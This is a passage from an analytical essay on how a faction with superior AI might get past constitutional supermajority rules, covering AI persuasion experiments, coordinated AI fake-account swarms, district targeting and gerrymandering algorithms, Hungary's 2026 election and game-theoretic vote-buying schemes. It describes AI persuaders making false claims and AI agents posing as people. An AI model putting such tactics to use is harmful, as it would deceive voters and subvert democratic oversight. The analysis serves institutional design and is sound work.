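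The arithmetic subtracts the effect of one side's arguments from the effect of the other's, which may be wrong. Each conversation in these experiments had only one persuader, so the results don't show what happens when a second AI replies. A voter who hears both might return to their original opinion or give up on the question.

A lead in persuasive skill may also be hard to keep. In the British experiments, a small model caught up with GPT-4o, which suggests that a rival wouldn't need the largest system to argue well. A better system could probably add only so much, since the AI already made about 37 factual claims in a typical conversation and people can read only so fast. But rivals would still need evidence about which conversations persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of the transcripts from their contest between AI and experts, partly because others could use them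 to train more persuasive models. A company with millions of users might collect far more of this evidence than its competitors.

Frequent use could also offset forgetting. If people discuss politics with the same assistant every week, its influence doesn't have to last ten months. Much of the danger from superior persuasion depends on whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or people get bored, a question that Hackenburg and colleagues leave for future research.

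### Winning without changing minds

A faction can also gain by getting more of its existing supporters to vote. Suppose 55 per cent of a million eligible voters support an amendment, and 60 per cent of each side turns out. The result is 330,000 votes to 270,000. Raising turnout among supporters by five points would lift the yes share from 55 to 57 per cent. To reach two-thirds this way, the faction would need 98 per cent of its supporters to vote.

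Mobilisation is much more effective when turnout is low. If only 30 per cent of opponents vote, the faction can win two-thirds by getting 49 per cent of its supporters to the polls. A rule that counts only votes cast is therefore easier to beat when the public isn't paying attention.

Turnout can strongly affect an election even without AI. Split Ticket's *How Democrats Won Wisconsin In 2025* (2025) attributes much of the Democratic-backed candidate's landslide in that year's state Supreme Court election to turnout, because people who vote in such elections lean further left than those who vote only for president.

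It is less clear whether AI can raise turnout. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, each candidate's chatbot raised the stated likelihood of voting among that candidate's supporters by about 2.5 points. There was no clear overall gain in Canada, and in Poland only one of the two candidates benefited. Some people who say they will vote also don't. For comparison, Vote Forward's *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* reports that the more successful of the campaign group's two kinds of letter raised actual turnout by 0.6 points.

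However, AI can prompt some actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that conversations with AI raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. They found no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most, so an AI that is poor at converting opponents might still be good at mobilising supporters. But voting can take much more effort than signing an online petition, so the effect on turnout may be smaller.

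Better testing can help a campaign decide whom to approach. Kalla and Broockman describe how Working America, a canvassing organisation, ran early experiments to find persuadable voters, who stayed persuadable until election day. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing targets from polls and intuition. AI could run and analyse many more such tests. The gain comes from finding the right people, not from personalising messages. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

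The same analysis could help a faction recruit candidates. AI could search for respected local people who share the faction's aims, check their records and help them campaign in districts where the faction would normally struggle to find anyone. We can only guess how many votes this would win, because these experiments tested voters rather than candidates. Even so, it could matter, because a small gain in votes can bring a much larger gain in seats.

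Coordinated fake accounts could change what people believe about one another. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of groups of AI agents that imitate how people behave together online. A thousand accounts that argue, joke and gradually come to agree could make an unpopular amendment look widely accepted. Even if nobody changed their opinion of the amendment, opponents might do nothing because they expected no one to join them, as in the coordination game. Schroeder and colleagues don't measure how many votes this could win, and they say the threat's ultimate impact is not predetermined.

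### What if the arguments are true?

If a faction's AI uses only accurate arguments to persuade 70 per cent of voters to support an amendment, and the amendment passes under a two-thirds rule, has the rule failed?

An objection to AI campaigning can't rest on persuasion alone. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that recent models shift attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements, but it calls persuasion a legitimate and central part of democratic debate. The dangers it identifies are foreign interference, the manipulation of vulnerable people and large-scale misinformation. Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, accepts that democracies depend on persuasion but adds that people must be able to consider reliable information about many positions.

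*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines persuasion and manipulation with an emphasis on hidden or unfair influence, often against the target's interests. Yet its test counts any significant shift of opinion as successful persuasion and manipulation, so an AI that changed someone's mind with a sound argument would score the same as one that tricked them. A regulator using such a test could end up restricting good arguments because they are persuasive.

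In practice, very persuasive AI has often been inaccurate. In the British experiments, the most persuasive conditions produced false or misleading claims about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent on average. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. Voters are poor at catching these errors. In the contest with human experts, the number of inaccurate claims a persuader made had almost no bearing on whether people felt they had been lied to. A faction that gave up accuracy for speed would therefore run little risk of its audience noticing.

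Disclosure wouldn't solve this. NPR reports that California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell people in the first message that they are texting with a virtual assistant. Voters may well have a right to know that, but Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot was equally persuasive whether it identified itself as an AI or claimed to be human.

Accurate arguments can still mislead by omission. An AI could truthfully list every benefit of letting a president appoint all the judges without mentioning that the president will soon be on trial. The opposition has to supply what is missing, so it matters a great deal whether voters also hear from an opponent with comparable AI and reach. If they do, and 70 per cent still favour the amendment, the threshold has worked as intended. The losing side may think the voters made a mistake, but supermajority rules do not guarantee that voters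 will choose well.

If voters hear only the faction's AI, their judgments would lack the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires, even if everything the AI tells them is true. The vote would be lawful and might even be wise, but the size of the majority would be poor evidence of wisdom or broad consent.

Such a majority might not last, either. If 13 of the 70 points came from recent conversations with the AI and faded as opinions did in the experiment with human experts, support would drop to about 59 per cent within ten months. The amendment would already be part of the constitution by the time support fell below the two-thirds needed to pass it.

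## How does about half the vote become two-thirds of the seats?

A faction with 55 per cent support would lose a referendum that required two-thirds, but the same support may win it two-thirds of the seats in a parliamentary election. In April 2026 the Hungarian party Tisza removed Fidesz from power after 16 years, under electoral rules that Fidesz had written. Tisza won 53.18 per cent of the list vote and 141 of 199 seats, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026). That was eight more seats than it needed to amend the constitution alone.

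### From votes to seats

In a single-member district, the candidate with the most votes takes the only seat. A party that won 53 per cent in every district would therefore win every seat. Losing parties usually get some seats because support varies from place to place.

For contests between two parties, there is a rule of thumb called the cube rule, which the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Alan Stuart made well known in 1950 using British results. If V is a party's share of the two-party vote and S is its share of the seats, then:

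S/(1 − S) = (V/(1 − V))³

For two-thirds of the seats, the left side is 2, so V/(1 − V) must be the cube root of 2, about 1.26, and V is about 55.8 per cent. For three-quarters of the seats, the left side is 3 and V is about 59.1 per cent. Raising an amendment threshold from two-thirds to three-quarters of the chamber therefore adds 8 points to the share of seats a party needs, but only about 3 points to the share of the vote.

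The rule works when a one-point gain near a tie changes the winner in about 3 per cent of the districts. If districts vote more alike, a small lead in votes wins even more seats. Tisza won 57.9 per cent of the combined Tisza and Fidesz vote, so the rule predicts that it would win about 77 of Hungary's 106 districts, but it won 96.

The cube rule also fits badly when a party's voters are concentrated in a few strongholds, when someone has drawn the boundaries to favour one side, or when there are more than two serious parties. In Britain's 2024 election, Labour won 63 per cent of the seats with 34 per cent of the vote, largely because its opponents were divided.

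### Hungary's five two-thirds majorities

Hungarians cast one vote for a local candidate and one for a party list. The districts fill 106 seats and the lists fill the other 93. The table gives the winning party's results since 2010. In the 2010 election, parliament was larger and districts could go to a second round. Fidesz's figures include its small ally, the KDNP.

| Election | Winner | List vote | Seats | Needed for two-thirds | Seats without winner compensation |
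|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 52.7% | 263 of 386 | 258 | 263 (not yet introduced) |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 44.9% | 133 of 199 | 133 | 127 |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49.3% | 133 of 199 | 133 | 128 |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54.1% | 135 of 199 | 133 | 130 |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53.2% | 141 of 199 | 133 | At least 133 |

Fidesz introduced winner compensation, shown in the last column, after 2010. Until then, a party whose candidate lost a district could add that candidate's votes to its list total, as *A mathematical evaluation of vote transfer systems* (2016) describes. Now the winner's party also adds the votes its candidate didn't need. In *Hungary Election*, Gizińska (2026) gives the example of a candidate who wins with 20,000 votes against a runner-up with 15,000. The winner needed only 15,001, so the other 4,999 go to the party's list.

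By Gizińska's figures, Fidesz would have missed two-thirds of the seats in 2014, 2018 and 2022 without this change. But Daily News Hungary reports that Political Capital, a Budapest research institute, judged that Tisza would comfortably have reached two-thirds without it.

Winner compensation gives the winning party more list seats than the old rule, which compensated only losing votes, but fewer than it would get with no compensation at all. Csató (2015), in *Between plurality and proportionality*, models a party that has over half of a two-party vote and wins every district. By his formulas, a party with 55 per cent of the vote gets 55 per cent of the list seats (about 51 of 93) if there is no compensation, 38 per cent (about 35) if only losing votes are compensated, and 42 per cent (about 39) if winners' surplus votes are too. Most of the winner's advantage comes from the districts. After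 winning 96 of them, Tisza needed only 37 list seats to reach the 133 required for a two-thirds majority.

Entry thresholds can further increase the winner's share of seats. A Hungarian party needs 5 per cent of the vote to win list seats, an alliance of two parties needs 10 per cent, and a larger alliance needs 15 per cent. Those that reach their threshold share all the list seats. The thresholds made little difference in 2026, when less than 3 per cent of votes went to parties that fell short. But if four parties each won 4.9 per cent, a party with 54 per cent of the vote would take two-thirds of the list seats. In Turkey in 2002, nearly half the votes went to parties below the 10 per cent threshold, and the AKP won 363 of 550 seats with 34 per cent of the vote, four seats short of two-thirds.

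A divided opposition also helps the largest party in the districts. In 2014 Fidesz won only 45 per cent of the list vote but took 96 districts, as many as Tisza would in 2026. A left-wing alliance and the far-right party Jobbik together won slightly more votes than Fidesz, but they ran against each other.

### Finding the votes that matter

Fidesz won its supermajorities without advanced AI. A faction with superior AI could exploit the same rules more precisely, beginning with where it campaigns.

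Nearly 6 million people voted in Hungary's districts in 2026, or about 56,000 in each. A faction that trails by 2 points in one district is about 1,100 votes behind, and can win by persuading fewer than 600 of its opponent's voters to switch. It could gain ten more seats this way by winning over fewer than 6,000 people across ten districts, about one in a thousand of all voters.

If a gain of 2 votes per 100 conversations lasts until polling day, as in the earlier campaign example, the faction would have to talk to half the voters in those ten districts, about 280,000 people. To get the same shift across the whole country, it would have to talk to 3 million. A few seats can decide whether a party holds two-thirds. Fidesz won exactly the number of seats it needed in 2014, and lost its two-thirds majority in a by-election the next year.

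The faction first has to know which ten districts to choose. Gizińska's February 2026 report cited simulations in which Tisza needed a lead of about 17 points to win two-thirds of the seats. In the election, it led by 14.6 points and won eight seats more than it needed for two-thirds. Better AI might forecast more accurately, but an error of two or three points is enough to make a campaign target the wrong districts. Opponents can also see which districts are close and campaign there.

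### Drawing districts by computer

A faction that controls the boundaries can gain seats by redrawing districts instead of winning over more voters. It usually does this by gerrymandering, which means packing opponents into a few districts that they win by huge margins and spreading its own supporters so that they narrowly win the rest.

In Csató's model, a minority party with perfect control of the map wins twice as large a share of districts as of votes. With one-third of the vote, it could take two-thirds of the districts by winning each with just over half of its votes. Csató considers such complete control almost impossible in practice.

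Computers can search for district maps that come close to the best one for a party. *Ranking with Partitioning* (2026) gives an algorithm for districts of a restricted rectangular form. It finds the map on which a party wins the most districts, and its running time stays manageable as the map grows. *Optimizing Districting Plans to Maximize Majority-Minority Districts via IPs and Local Search* (2025) shows how to search for maps with as many districts as possible in which an ethnic minority forms the majority. A faction could use similar methods with data on its own supporters.

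So drawing an aggressive map doesn't require a decisive AI advantage. It is harder to predict how people will vote once the map is in use. Suppose a party has 45 per cent of a two-party vote and draws a map that gives it 55 per cent in two-thirds of the districts and 25 per cent in the others. It wins two-thirds of the seats with a minority of the vote, but it would lose all of them if the national vote swung just over 5 points against it.

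American Republicans had a similar experience in the November 2026 midterm elections, after redrawing congressional districts in eight states. Boston 25 News' *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work* reports that Donald Trump would have won more than 54 per cent of the 2024 vote in all but one of the districts they hoped to gain. They lost most of these districts. By Cameron's count in *Why Republican redistricting flopped* (2026), they lost all nine of the redrawn seats that forecasters had rated as toss-ups or as leaning or likely Democratic.

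Two weeks after the election, Rakich (2026) found in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* that the Republicans had won more seats than they would have on the old maps. The new maps in Texas and Florida helped them, though North Carolina's may have backfired. CBS News' *Did Republican efforts to redistrict the House turn into a dummymander?*, published the day after the election, had raised the possibility that the new maps had helped the Democrats.

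AI could test a proposed map against thousands of possible vote swings and find a map that holds up under more of them. It could also direct a campaign to the districts with the thinnest margins. But some swings come from events that mapmakers can't foresee. Boston 25 News attributes the Democratic victory partly to anger over the economy and the war with Iran.

Computers also help expose gerrymanders. In the ensemble method, which *Adversarial Configurations for the ReCom Transition Function* (2026) explains, researchers generate a large sample of reasonable maps and check whether the proposed map is an outlier. If 95 per cent of the sample would give a party between 50 and 58 seats, a map that gives it 66 looks suspicious. The test limits cheating but doesn't prevent it, because a faction can run the same test and choose a map that gives it 58.

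### Dividing the opposition

A faction with 48 per cent of the vote in a district loses to a single opponent with 52 per cent, but if 5 of those 52 points go to another opposition candidate, the faction wins without gaining a vote. AI could help it find sympathetic independents, write their campaign material and inflame quarrels between its opponents. Splitting the opposition may be easier than winning its voters over, since they can move to another opposition candidate while still detesting the faction. But the chatbot experiments in elections tested whether people would change sides, so they don't show how well AI could split the opposition.

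Cruder methods already exist. In 2026, Fidesz narrowly won a district around the town of Sárvár where an independent candidate shared the name of Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar. Magyar alleges that this misled voters. In Italy in 2001, Silvio Berlusconi's alliance used decoy parties to exploit a system meant to compensate parties that won few districts. According to *Fair votes in practice* (2023), the alliance won so many list seats this way that it didn't have enough candidates to fill them.

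Opponents can respond by uniting. *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026) notes that only five parties submitted national lists in 2026, the fewest since 1990, as the opposition gathered behind Tisza. Fidesz had public money and the support of most traditional media, yet Political Capital's *The Desire for Change Swept Away the Orbán Regime* (2026) judges that Fidesz could neither split nor weaken Tisza. The rules that had punished a divided opposition now helped Tisza. Fidesz had adapted the system believing it would always be the largest party (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

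Any faction that relies on a winner's bonus runs that risk. A lasting AI lead would reduce the risk if it kept the faction in first place, but Fidesz also expected its advantages to last.

### Fairer boundaries, fairer seats or a different count

Independent boundary drawing stops a faction from choosing its own map, provided politicians can't keep rejecting maps until they get one they like. Even in Iowa, where nonpartisan officials draft the maps, *Computational Redistricting of Iowa's Congressional Districts* (Wang and Merrill, 2025) found evidence that partisan bias lay behind the rejection of the first draft.

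A neutral map can also turn a modest lead in votes into a huge lead in seats. Gizińska judged that Hungary's boundaries favoured Fidesz, but Tisza still won 96 of 106 districts. Independent boundaries might have given Tisza even more districts.

Proportional representation deals with this. If Hungary had allocated all 199 seats in proportion to the 2026 list vote, with the same 5 per cent threshold and counting method, Tisza would have won 109 seats and Fidesz 79. Tisza could still have governed alone, but Fidesz would have had more than the 67 members it needed to block an amendment. Fidesz rejected a proposal for a proportional system in 2023, according to the nationalist outlet Magyar Jelen.

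Tisza can now make the system more proportional, but it has less reason to do so. Topky's *Čaká Maďarsko veľká zmena?* reports that in July 2026 Márton Melléthei-Barna, a senior Tisza member, promised a law to minimise the chance of any party winning two-thirds of the seats. By November, according to Sereg's *A Tisza-kormány kifejezetten élvezi a Fidesz által kialakított választási rendszer előnyeit* (2026), Magyar would not rule out such majorities, and the law was still 18 months to two years away. Even in a more proportional system, a high threshold for entering parliament could bring back much of the winner's bonus, as it did in Turkey.

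A constitution could instead keep the electoral system but measure support for amendments in votes rather than seats. The parties supporting an amendment would need to have won, say, two-thirds of all votes at the last election, including votes for parties that won no seats. Under this rule, Tisza would have needed Fidesz's agreement, because it had 53 per cent of the vote by itself and 59 per cent with Mi Hazánk, the only other party in parliament. District boundaries, winner compensation and entry thresholds would no longer help a faction amend the constitution. Winning over the 6,000 voters who could bring it ten seats would move it only a tenth of a percentage point closer to two-thirds.

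One objection is that people who voted for Tisza to get rid of Fidesz didn't necessarily want Tisza to rewrite the constitution. Voters could decide that directly in a referendum, and Magyar has said that Hungary's new constitution must pass one, according to HotNews' *Peter Magyar promite o nouă Constituție și o nouă lege electorală* (2026). But if a simple majority is enough, winning a referendum is easier than winning two-thirds of the vote, and a faction with much better AI persuasion might win one.

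Requiring the consent of at least two parties would be weaker still. Tisza could have met that requirement with the support of Mi Hazánk's six members, and a faction without a willing partner could set up a decoy party. It would help to set a minimum size for the second party. If the minimum were a fifth of the vote, only Fidesz would have qualified in 2026. Even then, the second party's legislators would decide whether it consented, so a faction that couldn't win over the party's voters could still try to buy its legislators.

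## What does it cost to buy the missing votes in a legislature?

Suppose an amendment has 60 votes in a chamber of 100 and needs 67. The faction behind it gives up on winning more seats and decides to buy the seven missing votes. It can pay in forms other than cash, some of them legal, such as investment in a legislator's district. Sometimes one vote is enough. In 2024, Mexico's government was one vote short of two-thirds in the Senate for its judicial reform until an opposition senator supported it.

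The price depends heavily on whether anyone is bidding against the faction, and on what conditions the faction can attach to its payments.

### Bidding against a rival

Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, model a contest between two buyers. The first offers legislators money to vote for a change. A rival who prefers the present law sees these offers and can then spend up to W to win votes back. In the simplest case, legislators have no views of their own and vote for whoever offers more, or for the present law if the offers are equal.

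The faction needs 67 of the 100 votes, but it spends less in total if it pays more than 67 members. If it pays exactly 67, the rival has to win back only one and can spend all of W on that member, so the faction has to pay each of the 67 just over W, or about 67W in total. If it pays 80, the rival has to win back 14, so each member needs only a little over W/14 and the total falls to about 5.7W. If it pays all 100, the rival has to win back 34, and the total is about 2.9W. The payments should be equal, because the rival would start with any member who got less.

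In a chamber of n members where k votes are needed, the blocking minority is n − k + 1. The faction's least cost is therefore:

nW/(n − k + 1)

For a chamber of 100, this is 2W at 51 votes, 2.9W at 67, 3.8W at 75 and 9.1W at 90. *Sequential Legislative Lobbying* (Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets, 2012) shows how to calculate this multiple of W, called the hurdle factor, for other voting rules.

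In this model, the supermajority threshold helps determine how much a faction must spend to pass an amendment. If opponents can spend $10 million, a faction with $30 million can buy two-thirds of the chamber, and one with $91 million can buy 90 per cent. The price also depends on how much opponents will actually spend on the vote. Ten million people who each stand to lose $100 have a combined $1 billion at stake, but if they raise only $10 million, the faction still needs just $30 million for two-thirds.

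*Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019) tested the model with people playing the two buyers and a computer casting the votes of seven legislators. As the model predicted, the players bought more votes than they needed, and the number they bought generally rose and fell with the circumstances in the way it predicted. The model was much less accurate about the number and size of the bribes they offered. Its multiples are a better guide to which rules cost more to overcome than to how much a buyer would spend.

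### Legislators with convictions

Suppose the rival can't win over any of the amendment's 60 supporters. Each of the 40 opponents would need $1 million to vote against their convictions, and the rival has $10 million.

With no rival, the seven missing votes would cost $7 million. If a rival had $10 million to spend, buying only seven would cost $77 million, because the rival could spend all its money on any one of them. The cheapest approach is to buy 14 members, twice as many as the faction lacks, at $2.25 million each, for a total of $31.5 million. The rival would then have to win back eight, which it couldn't afford. The same calculation gives about $48 million under a three-quarters rule and $76 million under a 90 per cent rule.

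If each opponent would instead need $10 million to switch, the two-thirds majority would cost $120 million. The faction would buy only eight or nine votes because each extra member would be so expensive. Members' convictions therefore protect a constitution even if its defenders have no money, but a rich enough faction can still buy the votes unless at least 34 members refuse to sell at any price.

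Opponents rarely all want the same amount. *On Buying Legislatures* (Snyder, 1991) finds that a lobbyist who knows each legislator's position will pay the largest bribes to those who are slightly opposed, and less to firm supporters and firm opponents. Knowing what each opponent would accept saves the buyer money. Suppose there is no rival buyer and the seven cheapest opponents would accept $100,000, $200,000 and so on up to $700,000. A buyer who knows each price pays $2.8 million, while one who has to offer all seven the same amount pays $4.9 million.

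### The advantage of moving last

The model lets the rival make its offers last, which some economists think is arbitrary. Fehrler and Schneider quote Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, who ask what would stop the other group from approaching legislators at the same time. Groseclose and Snyder justify the order by arguing that people who want change have to build a coalition first, and those defending the present law can then attack it.

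That model fits an amendment whose sponsors must publish a text and wait months for the vote, but it fits less well if the faction controls the timetable. Le Breton and colleagues describe a different model, by Eddie Dekel, Matthew Jackson and Asher Wolinsky, in which both sides can keep raising their offers. If the budgets are fixed, the legislators are indifferent and a simple majority is enough, the side with more money wins, even if it has less than twice as much as the other side.

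The faction might even be able to move last. Its opponents would then have to pay members in advance to vote no, and the faction could look for the 67 who were cheapest to buy. By the same arithmetic as before, the faction would need just over two-thirds of its opponents' budget to win under a two-thirds rule, compared with 2.9 times their budget if it moved first.

Speed can matter more than wealth in buying votes. If a faction's AI could negotiate with 100 legislators on the afternoon of the vote, while its opponents needed a week, the faction could wait until its opponents had committed their funds before making its offers.

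### A majority for almost nothing

The price can fall much further if the faction is the only buyer. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2004) describes an offer that can get a measure passed at almost no cost, even if every legislator opposes the measure.

Suppose each of 100 members would lose the equivalent of $1 million if an amendment passed under a two-thirds rule. The faction promises each of them $1 for voting yes, and a little over $1 million more if that vote proves decisive, meaning that the amendment passes with exactly 67 votes. A member can then reason as follows:

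- If fewer than 66 others vote yes, the amendment fails whatever I do, so I may as well take the dollar.
- If more than 66 others vote yes, it passes whatever I do, so I may as well take the dollar.
- If exactly 66 others vote yes, my vote carries the amendment, but the faction makes up my loss.

Each member does better by voting yes, whatever the others do. So all 100 vote yes, nobody's vote is decisive, and the faction gets its amendment for $100. Together the members lose $100 million. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because each member still gains by breaking any promise to vote no.

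The faction could do the same with offers to only 68 members. The vote would then be 68 to 32 and look hard-fought.

Raising the threshold from 67 to 75 or 90 makes no difference to this scheme. Only unanimity defeats it, because every vote is then decisive and the faction has to pay all 100 members in full. Incorruptible members can have a similar effect. If 33 members will always vote no, the faction needs all 67 of the others, so each is decisive and the price is over $67 million. But if only 32 are incorruptible, the faction has one vote to spare and the price drops back to almost nothing.

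Real legislators are harder to buy because they have to believe that the faction could and would pay a very large sum if the vote were close, and because they care about being seen to vote yes. If a public yes vote would by itself cost each member the equivalent of $200,000, perhaps by hurting their chances of re-election, the faction has to pay 68 members that much whether or not the vote is close, for a total of $13.6 million.

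Parties also help if they can punish members who defy the party line. If members agreed before the offers arrived to fine anyone who voted yes, and could enforce that agreement, the payoffs would shift in their favour.

Dal Bó also considers letting members vote secretly on whether to switch to unanimity before they vote on a proposal. This prevents a faction from capturing the vote for free. The amount of protection depends on how many members must agree to the switch. If all of them must, the faction can block the switch by compensating one member. If any one member can order the switch, the faction has to compensate all of them, but then any member can veto any proposal.

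### Should legislators vote in secret?

The scheme works only if the faction can see how each member voted. In a secret ballot, it can only tie payment to whether the amendment passes, so it has to compensate 67 members in full to be sure of winning. In the example, secrecy raises the price from $100 to over $67 million.

When legislators vote in secret, citizens can't see who sold their votes. They can only throw out the whole chamber or nobody, so honest members suffer along with corrupt ones, and the next chamber may be no more honest. With public voting, citizens can remove just the members who supported a bad amendment. Dal Bó concludes that votes should be secret unless public pressure is both strong and well informed. If a faction has already persuaded voters to support a harmful amendment, public voting helps the faction, because legislators who resist will lose votes at the next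 election.

Secrecy is less effective in other models. Vardy and Morgan (2007), in *On the Buyability of Voting Bodies*, find that secret ballots work well against vote buying when interest groups compete. The journal version adds that secret ballots are much less effective without competition, which is the more likely situation if one faction is far ahead of everyone else.

Bandeira is even more pessimistic. In Bandeira's model, a leader can bribe or threaten legislators, and no rule short of unanimity holds under secret voting. Dal Bó assumes that the buyer wants to be certain of winning whatever members expect of each other, while Bandeira lets the leader benefit from those expectations. If everyone thinks 70 others will accept a bribe, nobody has a reason to refuse one, however small.

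Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019), in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, reach a similar result for a buyer who makes offers in public. The buyer spends least by offering small bribes to a large majority, because each member accepts believing that the proposal will pass anyway. They find that capture costs more when a high voting threshold is combined with a diverse membership.

The price of a vote therefore depends partly on whether legislators believe the faction will win. A faction that can make its victory look inevitable, by flooding the news with predictions or the internet with invented supporters, may not have to pay much for votes. I would not rely on a secret ballot against such a faction, and for a constitutional amendment, a secret ballot doesn't seem worth losing the public record of how legislators voted.

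### Bribes or threats

In Bandeira's model, legislators oppose a grasping leader because one of them might take over the job. The price of a member's vote is the value of that job multiplied by the member's chance of getting it. Under a two-thirds rule in a chamber of 100, the smallest opposition that can block the leader has 34 members, so each has a 1 in 34 chance. Buying the 67 votes needed then costs about twice what the job is worth. Under a 90 per cent rule, the smallest blocking opposition has 11 members, so each has a 1 in 11 chance, and buying 90 votes costs about eight times what the job is worth.

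But the leader can also use force, and 11 people are easier to lock up than 34. If the leader has the means to crush the smallest blocking group, nobody will want to join it, so the leader doesn't have to bribe anyone. A higher threshold makes bribery more expensive but repression easier, so Bandeira finds that the safest rules are neither very low nor very high.

The same logic applies to milder threats. A wealthy faction could promise to fund a challenger against any legislator who votes no, and it could keep that promise more easily against 11 people than against 34.

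Bandeira also finds that a large legislature is harder to subvert, but only if enough of its members have a real prospect of power. Members who could never replace the leader have nothing to gain by holding out. A lasting AI lead could put most of a chamber in that position. If legislators come to believe that no one outside the faction will govern again, the price of their votes falls without the faction spending anything.

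### How much would AI change?

It seems that either money already buys less in politics than these models might suggest, or politicians cost less. Dal Bó cites figures in which certain American interest groups received political benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spent. According to Fehrler and Schneider, lobbyists working on tax issues gave members of Congress $9.6 million in the first three quarters of 2017, shortly before Congress passed a major tax reform. That is about $18,000 for each of the 535 members.

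Dal Bó thinks cheap capture may be part of the explanation. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) offer a more innocent one. They argue that people mostly give to campaigns because they like taking part in politics, not to buy policy. If so, a large amount of new money would change fewer votes than its size suggests. But their argument is about ordinary donors, not a faction that gives money in order to rewrite the constitution.

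AI companies and their investors have become large political donors. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the opposing side. This money went into the campaign for the 2026 midterm elections, not into votes on a constitutional amendment, but AI money funded both sides, so the rival's budget W was not zero in this case.

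If one faction gained most of the wealth from AI, a higher threshold would mainly delay its purchase of the missing votes. Suppose its budget doubled every year while its opponents' stayed the same. Raising the requirement from 67 votes to 90 would roughly triple the price, which would delay the purchase by about 20 months.

Better information would help the faction even without more money. AI could use speeches, votes and donations to estimate what each legislator wants and who is only slightly opposed. A member who would refuse $1 million might vote yes in return for a hospital, which could cost the faction less than a bribe if it controls the budget.

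Easier bargaining might matter more. Dal Bó points out that complicated offers are hard to explain quickly and safely, and tend to start arguments. An AI system could explain them to 100 people at once and keep all the deals consistent. The journal version of *On the buyability of voting bodies* shows that if the first buyer can make payments depend on both a member's vote and the overall share of votes, it can get its way for almost as little as if it had no competitor. The multiple of 2.9 would then offer very little protection.

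Bribery is a crime, and AI doesn't stop a legislator from going to the police. If each member approached has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the offer, the faction has a 7 per cent chance of exposure if it approaches seven members and a 63 per cent chance if it approaches 100. Buying more votes than necessary is the best strategy in the models because they leave out this risk. The risk also gives the faction a reason to prefer legal favours, such as promising jobs to a whole district. Dal Bó warns that public voting may not protect against such favours, since constituents who get the benefit won't punish their representative for the vote.

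The other limit is that AI could also help the faction's opponents bargain. Legislators who all expect to lose from an amendment could use AI to draw up an enforceable pact before anyone makes them an offer. Donors scattered across a country could pool their money sooner, which would raise W. Both require the opponents to have good enough AI and to start in time.

### The price of stopping a change

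If the faction instead wants to keep the constitution as it is, it only has to buy enough votes to block an amendment. A higher threshold for passing amendments reduces the number of votes it needs.

The table uses Groseclose and Snyder's model for a chamber of 100 indifferent members. In each case, the side opposing the faction spends last.

| Votes an amendment needs | Faction's cost to pass it, as a multiple of opponents' budget | Votes needed to block it | Faction's cost to block it, as a multiple of reformers' budget |
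|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 2.0 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 67 | 2.9 | 34 | 1.5 |
| 75 | 3.8 | 26 | 1.3 |
| 90 | 9.1 | 11 | 1.1 |

The difference is larger when members have convictions. Suppose 80 members support a reform that would limit the faction's power and 20 oppose it. Each supporter would need $1 million to change sides, and the reformers have no money. Under simple majority rule, the faction has to buy 30 members to block the reform, for $30 million. It has to buy 14 under a two-thirds rule and six under a three-quarters rule. At 90 per cent it doesn't have to buy anyone, because 80 votes are not enough to pass the reform.

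Blocking an amendment can also be easier to hide than passing one where absence counts as a no vote, as it does in Germany and Hungary. A faction may need only a few members to miss the vote and claim to be ill, whereas passing an amendment requires members to vote for it in public.

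## Can a faction use the same rule to keep what it has taken?

A supermajority threshold protects a provision that a faction pushed through during a brief advantage as much as one that nearly everyone wanted.

That protection has legitimate uses. Goldstein and Salib point out that a rich elite can make a believable promise to share its wealth by giving everyone the vote, because taking the vote back requires either broad consent or a coup. The same requirement keeps a faction's privileges in place.

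Suppose that at each election the faction's opponents have a 50 per cent chance of winning a simple majority and a 10 per cent chance of winning two-thirds. The faction's privileges would have about a 3 per cent chance of surviving five elections if it put them in an ordinary law, and about a 59 per cent chance if it put them in the constitution, where repeal takes two-thirds. With elections every four years, an AI lead of a few months could shape a country's politics for 20 years.

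### Chile's designers expected to lose

General Augusto Pinochet's military government wrote Chile's constitution in 1980. Voters refused him another term in 1988 and an elected president took over in 1990, but the constitution stayed in force. Amending it required the votes of three-fifths or two-thirds of each chamber, depending on the chapter. The Chilean sociologist Manuel Antonio Garretón used the term "authoritarian enclaves" for a former regime's institutions or rules that keep their power after it has lost office and are hard to remove.

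One enclave was the Senate. The centre-left coalition that won the 1989 election took 22 of the 38 elected seats, but the outgoing regime had filled nine more by appointment. With 22 of the 47 senators, the coalition couldn't pass even an ordinary law without help from the other side, and a constitutional amendment needed at least 29 votes.

Chile's electoral system also favoured the second-placed list. Each district had two seats, and the leading list won both only if it got at least twice as many votes as the runner-up. A list with just over a third of the vote could therefore take half the seats. In a Santiago Senate race in 1989, Ricardo Lagos of the centre-left won about 31 per cent of the vote and lost to Jaime Guzmán, one of the main drafters of the constitution, who won 17 per cent. Lagos's list won 62 per cent in total, less than double the nearly 33 per cent for Guzmán's list, so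 it got only one seat, which went to Lagos's running mate.

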